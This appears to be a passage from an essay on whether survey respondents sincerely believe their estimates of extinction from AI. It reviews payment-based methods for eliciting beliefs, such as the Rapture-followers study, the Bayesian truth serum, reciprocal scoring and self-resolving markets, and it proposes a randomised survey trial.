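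If Ruth holds the median view from 2023, a 15% chance of extinction by 2100, then turning down a bet that gives her $100 now and requires her to repay $200 in four years would not show whether she believes her number. Her estimate amounts to a chance of less than 1% over those four years. At 2% interest, someone who saw no risk of extinction could promise to repay $108 for $100 now. Ruth could promise $109, so repaying $200 would be a very bad deal for her.

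### Five dollars before the end of the world

Some people do believe that the world is about to end. Harold Camping, an American Christian broadcaster, announced that the Rapture would take place on 21 May 2011. He said that God would take the saved up to heaven, and that everyone else would face months of torment before God destroyed the universe in October. His network, Family Radio, spread the message around the world.

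Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *The economics of faith*, tried to measure a religious belief with money. Shortly before the Rapture was due, they offered Camping's followers a choice between $5 now and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later, after the predicted date. They made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but don't set a date.

The study needed a comparison group because someone might take $5 today out of impatience, need for the money, or doubt that a researcher she has just met will ever send a larger sum later. The Adventists had the same reasons to take the money now, but they would wait for fairly modest sums. Nearly all of Camping's followers preferred $5 now even to $500 after the date.

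A follower who cares only about the money should prefer the $5 if it is worth more than (1 − *p*) × $500, where *p* is the chance that the later payment will be useless to her. That requires *p* to be above 99%. Even if ordinary impatience and distrust alone made $5 now as good as $10 in four weeks, *p* would still have to be above 98%.

Strictly, this is the probability that she will have no use for the money, which is not quite the probability of the Rapture. A follower who believed in the date but feared being left behind could still have wanted $500 in June. Refusing it suggests that she was confident both of the date and of her own place in heaven.

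The followers clearly meant what they said. Partisans in the political surveys gave up much of their bias for a chance of winning a prize or a few cents per answer, but a follower who privately gave the prophecy only a 10% chance of being right, and took the $5 to keep up appearances, would have given up $445 on average. Augenblick and colleagues believe theirs was the first study to use payments to elicit religious beliefs, and its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody sincerely believes in an imminent apocalypse.

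A follower with serious doubts might still have refused the $500. Augenblick and colleagues model faith as something people demand, following Pascal's argument that believing in God is a good wager because the reward could be infinite. On that model, people should hold a belief less firmly as it becomes more expensive, yet the followers hardly reacted to the price. They may have been too certain for the price to matter. But a doubter might also have thought that accepting money for after the Rapture was a betrayal that could mean losing her salvation, which no sum could make up for. The experiment shows that the followers' commitment was real, though it can't entirely separate how likely they thought the Rapture was from how much they wanted to be faithful.

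Followers who expected to be saved had good reason to look forward to 21 May, so their belief can't simply have been dread turned into a probability. But hope may have helped produce it, since people can talk themselves into what they long for as easily as into what they fear.

Camping's followers differ from poll respondents in almost every relevant way. They chose to join a group that taught a particular date, heard the arguments for it repeatedly, and met other people who shared their conviction. Their belief was about the next few weeks, and they were nearly certain of it. A pollster picks Ruth at random and telephones her. Nobody has taught her that the chance is 20%, no group expects her to say so, and she may not have thought about the question before.

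The two kinds of forecast also differ in whether survival can refute them. On the morning of 22 May 2011, everyone could see that Camping had been wrong, because he had ruled out what they were seeing. Survival on any day up to 2100 cannot refute a 15% forecast of extinction in the same way, because that forecast allows for survival.

The experiment would not work on such a forecast either. A 15% chance of extinction by 2100 amounts to only about 0.015% over four weeks, far too small to affect anyone's choice between the payments.

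## Can people be scored against each other's answers instead?

In peer prediction, researchers pay people based on how their answers compare with other people's answers. They can pay everyone within days, so Ruth could earn money for her estimate whether or not humanity survives until 2100.

The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match. Lehmann describes a computer game from 2004 in which pairs of players saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. If a pollster paid Ruth for matching a stranger's estimate of the probability of extinction, she would do best to ignore her own 20% and give the number she thinks most people would choose. More elaborate schemes try to pay people the most for reporting what they think themselves.

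### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed the best known of these, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. A survey about extinction could use it like this:

1. Ruth says whether she thinks the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is below 10%, or 10% or more.
2. She predicts what percentage of respondents will choose each answer.
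3. When everyone has finished, the pollster adds together a score for her answer and a score for her predictions.

Someone who chose answer *k* receives

ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + *α* × Σ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

Here *x* is the share of people who chose an answer, *y* is the average share that people predicted for it, and *p* is the person's own prediction. The sum covers all the possible answers, and *α* is a positive number that sets how much the predictions count. (The average is a geometric mean, which is close to the ordinary average when the predictions are similar.)

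Suppose 60% of people choose "10% or more" and the average prediction was that 50% would. Everyone who chose it scores ln(0.60/0.50), or 0.18, and everyone who chose "below 10%" scores ln(0.40/0.50), or −0.22. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. With *α* at 1, Ruth would lose only 0.005 for predicting 55%, while someone who predicted 30% would lose 0.19.

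The argument that this makes Ruth honest relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose everyone thinks it equally likely that 70% or 30% of the public privately puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Ruth's own estimate is that high, which is more likely if the figure is 70%, so she should think there is a 70% chance that it is. Her best prediction of the figure is then 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%, or 58%. Someone with an estimate below 10% reasons the same way and predicts 42%.

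If the true figure is 70%, the average prediction will be only about 53%, because the people with low estimates pull it down. "10% or more" will then be surprisingly common. The table shows Ruth's score for her answer if everyone else answers honestly.

| Ruth's answer | If 70% have high estimates | If 30% do | What Ruth expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10% or more" (honest) | +0.28 | −0.43 | +0.07 |
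| "Below 10%" | −0.43 | +0.28 | −0.22 |

Honesty is the best strategy here only under strong assumptions. Everyone has to start with the same view of how opinions might be distributed (a common prior), depart from it only because of their own opinion, and expect the others to be honest. The sample also has to be large, because the pollster compares predictions with the shares who actually chose each answer.

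People probably don't share a common prior about extinction. According to Lehmann, data from forecasting studies show that people often start from very different priors. Suppose Martin, who puts the chance at 15%, has mostly sceptical friends. He is convinced that only 20% of people will choose "10% or more", and that the average prediction will be 40%. He therefore expects to score −0.69 if he answers honestly and +0.29 if he lies. A pollster could check whether people who give the same answer also make the same prediction, as they should if they share a prior. Lehmann knows of no study that has reported this check.

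The truth serum also needs a fixed list of answers, so a pollster would have to divide the percentage scale into ranges, which can produce strange results. Lehmann describes a study in which experts chose among ranges for future changes in energy prices. For Australian oil, forecasts of an 11–25% rise and of a rise above 50% both earned high scores, while forecasts of a 26–50% rise earned a negative one. Extinction estimates could easily produce similar oddities, since people favour round numbers, and moving a boundary from 10% to 11% could shift a large group into a different range.

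### Do people become more honest?

Most researchers who have tested the truth serum told respondents that honest answers would earn the most, but didn't explain the formula. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. These experiments therefore test whether people respond to that claim, and provide little evidence about the formula itself.

In a 2017 experiment that Lehmann reviews, Frank and co-authors had people flip coins and roll dice at home and report the results. Heads and high numbers paid more, so people had a reason to lie. Some also read that an algorithm could detect truth-telling and that the top third of scorers would receive an extra 50 cents, and this group exaggerated less. Showing people their scores along the way made little further difference.

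This is encouraging if the worry is that Ruth thinks the probability is 2% but says 20%. However, she may have no clear answer to conceal, unlike someone who has flipped a coin and knows which report is true.

A 2013 experiment by Weaver and Prelec is closer to the nonattitude reading. They asked people which names and terms they recognised, and included some that didn't exist. People who had read that honesty would pay claimed to recognise fewer of the invented ones, even when they earned a small sum for every item they claimed to know. A pollster asking about extinction might get a similar effect by offering "I have no view" as an answer, because the truth serum can reward that answer too if it is surprisingly common. Ordinary payments for accuracy can reward "don't know" only if the researcher sets an amount for it, as Bullock and his colleagues did with partisans.

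Later results are less favourable. Two come from registered reports, in which researchers commit to their methods and analysis before collecting data. In *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022) tried to repeat an earlier finding that the truth serum changed people's answers on rating scales. They found no significant difference between the truth-serum group and people simply paid for taking part. They did find weak evidence that predicting other people's answers can change a person's own. This could quite easily happen with questions about extinction, because being asked how many people will say "10% or more" suggests that a fair number will.

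Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, randomly assigned 877 people to ordinary payment, the truth serum, or the truth serum with part of the money paid midway to build trust. People in the truth-serum groups agreed less with socially undesirable statements, the opposite of what Neville and Williams expected, and the early payment didn't significantly help. Given this result, Lehmann's conclusion that telling people honesty pays "robustly improves the accuracy of reports" looks too optimistic.

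Perhaps most people were already honest. In *Incentives in surveys*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) found that the truth serum had no effect on ordinary questions about health and well-being. When they pre-selected an answer, the truth serum made people less likely to leave it in place on the well-being questions, apparently because they put in more effort, but it made no difference on the health questions. So the truth serum may sometimes stop people from simply accepting what a survey suggests, which would be useful for a question where people take hints from the scale.

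### Predicting the other group

Researchers can also pay people for coming close to a group's combined estimate, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's. In proxy scoring, they use an ordinary scoring rule but replace the outcome with the average of other people's estimates. In reciprocal scoring, they divide forecasters into separate groups and reward them for coming close to another group's median.

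Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain with a simple model why this might encourage honesty. A forecaster cares about being right, with weight *a*, and about the prize for being close to the others, with weight *b*. Her best report is then

(*a* × her own estimate + *b* × the average she expects from others) / (*a* + *b*)

In the model, everyone receives unbiased information about the truth. A forecaster therefore has no reason to expect the others' average to differ from her own estimate, so the formula gives her own estimate. But suppose Ruth's estimate is 20%, she thinks most people will say 4%, and the prize matters three times as much to her as being right. She should report (20 + 3 × 4)/4, or 8%. The larger the prize, the further her answer moves from her belief. Her answer would still match her belief if she trusted the others' judgment enough to adopt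 4% herself, but she may think they haven't been paying attention.

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that they could soon check. After exclusions, 1,284 people from Prolific forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. For each, they gave a middle estimate and four others to show how uncertain they were. Researchers randomly divided them into three groups:

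- One group competed for $100 prizes for coming closest to the actual outcomes.
- Another competed for the same prizes by coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters.
- A control group learned that nobody would score their forecasts and that the winners would be drawn at random.

The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations. Lower numbers are better, and zero is the control group's average error. Even the control group's median is below zero because a few very poor forecasters raised its average.

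| Scoring | Middle estimate | All five estimates | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |

On the middle estimate, reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against outcomes, and both worked better than no scoring. When all five estimates counted, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than scoring against outcomes. People in both scored groups also took longer and typically consulted more sources than the control group, so at least some of the improvement probably came from extra effort.

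Lehmann objects that this wasn't really reciprocal scoring, because people were trying to match superforecasters rather than each other. The participants may well have assumed that superforecasters would be nearly right, in which case the best way to match them was to work out the truth. People trying to match others as uninformed as themselves would have had less reason to work it out.

This objection matters even more for extinction. The superforecasters' median of 1% in the tournament is public, so Ruth can look it up. If a pollster paid her for coming close to their estimate, she could say 1% and collect the money without changing her own view, and the pollster wouldn't learn what she believes.

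Proxy scoring has had some success with unlikely events. Lehmann reports that a 2025 study of low-probability judgments by Atanasov and co-authors found that it made people significantly more accurate than asking them without incentives, and about as accurate as scoring them against the outcomes. But a method that improves estimates of rare events with known frequencies may not help with an event that has no known frequency, because a group's average is a good substitute for the truth only if its members know something about the event.

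### Markets and matching

A prediction market normally pays traders according to what happens. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes one that pays them without needing to know the outcome. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. When it closes, the last few people receive a fixed fee, and everyone else earns money for having moved the forecast towards the final one.

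If the forecast was *q* before Ruth arrived, she changed it to *r*, and the final forecast is *f*, she earns

*f* × ln(*r* / *q*) + (1 − *f*) × ln((1 − *r*) / (1 − *q*))

Suppose she raises the forecast from 10% to 20%. She earns 0.044 if the market closes at 20% and loses 0.037 if it closes at 10%. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, nobody earns anything.

The last person's answer is used in place of the truth because she has seen what everybody before her thought. This works only if each participant has some information of their own that is independent of the others' once the truth is known. Ruth and Martin may both be relying on the same news stories about AI. If a hundred people did that, the last forecaster would see a hundred reactions to the same evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues say that testing the design on real people is the most important next step.

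Researchers have tried simpler markets that pay according to their own closing price. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, people privately saw balls drawn from an urn and traded on the share that were black. This market was as accurate as an ordinary one, but very few participants passed the comprehension check, so participants may have thought they were in an ordinary market. In a smaller experiment, with 78 people, such markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

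Choice-matching, which is easier to explain, pairs a question nobody can check with one that researchers can soon check. Ruth would say whether the chance of extinction is at least 10%, and also forecast whether AI will pass some test by next summer. Her pay would depend on how accurately she and the people who gave the same answer on extinction forecast the test result. If she expects people who share her view of extinction to make the best forecasts, she can expect to earn the most by stating that view honestly.

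The scheme fails if opinions about extinction have little to do with expectations for next summer. That seems to be a problem for AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the strongest believers in AI risk in the 2022 tournament made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. If Ruth expects both groups to do equally well on the test question, she has no financial reason to prefer one answer on extinction over the other.

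### Who is good at predicting other people?

The tournament also used peer prediction with specialists and superforecasters. Participants sometimes had to forecast what their peers would forecast, and earned rewards for accuracy (Clancy 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). This was only a small part of the design. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The extinction tournament*, the tournament mostly asked people with good records for their honest impressions.

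The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This could mean that the lower estimates are more trustworthy, because someone who understands why others disagree with her may have considered more arguments.

But the same result could appear even if nobody understood anyone else's views. Suppose 80 forecasters put the chance of extinction at 1%, 20 put it at 10%, and each assumes that everyone else agrees. The median is 1%, so the 80 predict it perfectly and the 20 miss by nine percentage points. The best predictors then have the lower estimates only because most people share their view. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it even after four months of discussion, which fits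 this explanation.

Accuracy at predicting events, by contrast, had no clear link with the forecasters' estimates of existential risk. In other data, the link between agreeing with others and being right varies. Lehmann describes a study by Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock that used proxy scores to look for skilled forecasters before their questions resolved. The scores predicted later accuracy extremely well in one dataset and barely at all in another.

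In their paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend measuring how well forecasters predict each other's answers, in addition to ordinary accuracy. They mainly have top forecasters in mind. Ordinary respondents' predictions of each other's answers might be informative even without scoring. If Ruth says 20% but expects most people to say 1%, she sees her view as unusual, and she can't have chosen 20% because it seemed like the normal answer.

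### A sincere feeling earns as much as a belief

These schemes are least useful for the hardest case, in which Ruth feels dread and sincerely concludes that the chance must be about 20%. Prelec designed the truth serum for subjective questions, so it ought to work for feelings. Suppose a pollster replaced the two answers in the truth-serum example with "AI makes me uneasy" and "AI doesn't make me uneasy". If the uneasy share of the public were either 70% or 30%, every number in the table would stay the same. When Ruth bases her estimate on her dread, she can expect other people to do the same, and "10% or more" may well be surprisingly common.

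Payment might still make her think harder. In an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, people guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the right one, and could do extra unpaid work to draw a marble from it. Those who earned money by betting on other people's guesses did more of this work than those who received a fixed sum, but less than those who bet directly on the boxes.

Ruth has no marbles to draw, so if she works harder on the extinction question, she will probably look up what experts say and move towards one of their figures. Her answer may be better informed, and she may sincerely believe it. But if a researcher wanted to know what she believed before the survey, paying her would have changed the belief they were trying to measure.

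A group of ordinary people might also settle on a familiar number. Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer, whichever answer it is. Each can say zero without trying, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. All three doing the serious work is the only stable outcome if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will always do it, and expect anyone else who does it to reach the same answer.

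It may be reasonable to assume that there is an Anna among experienced forecasters. Ruth has no reason to assume this about a random sample of the public, and even people who did the work wouldn't necessarily reach the same answer about extinction. She might choose 50% because it is in the middle, 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero, or a figure that was recently in the news. If others chose the same number, they would all earn well, and their answers would look like a consensus.

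To test whether such a consensus was only a convention, researchers could run the scheme with one group answering in percentages and another answering in the form "1 in X". If the first group settled on 5% and the second on 1 in a million, each group would have agreed on a number that seemed natural on its scale rather than on how likely extinction is.

### A trial with ordinary respondents

No one appears to have published a survey that uses any of these schemes on the public's estimates of extinction. Lehmann lists uses on research misconduct, crime, energy prices and philosophical questions, but not extinction. The closest example is his hypothetical Bayesian market, in which people bet on how many others will answer yes when asked whether the chance of a major crisis from AI this century is at least *x*%. Finding someone's probability to the nearest percentage point could take 100 such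 questions, which he considers impractical.

After reviewing more than 25 schemes, Lehmann doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. The evidence that they work is sparse and weak, mainly because most are so complicated that researchers can't explain them to respondents. A payment Ruth doesn't understand can't give her a reason to be honest, and a pollster who tells her that honesty pays the most may be saying something false. Lehmann also points out that simply asking people usually works quite well, so a scheme is worth using only if it works better.

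A trial on extinction would therefore need to compare the truth serum with simply asking. Researchers could randomly divide people into three groups, all of which could answer "I have no view":

- The first group says whether the chance of extinction is below 10%, or 10% or more.
- The second also predicts how many people will choose each answer, but earns nothing extra for it.
- The third does the same and earns money under the truth serum, after a practice round on questions about everyday opinions.

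Comparing the first two groups would show whether predicting other people's answers changes what people say. Comparing the second and third would show the effect of the payment. If fewer people who distrust AI companies said "10% or more" when they were paid, some of them had probably been exaggerating, or had thought again. Recording how long people took and whether they looked anything up would help distinguish exaggeration from further thought. If many more people chose "I have no view", that would support the nonattitude reading. If nothing changed, people might have been reporting a belief or a sincere inference from dread, or they might not have understood the payment.

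In a 2012 survey, John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices, how many of their colleagues had, and how many of those colleagues would admit it. A pollster could also adapt the last question and ask Ruth how many people she thinks give a higher probability of extinction in surveys than they believe. She may be more willing to say that other people exaggerate than to admit that she does. This question should come last, because the truth serum rewards honesty only if people expect everyone else to be honest, and the question suggests that they aren't.
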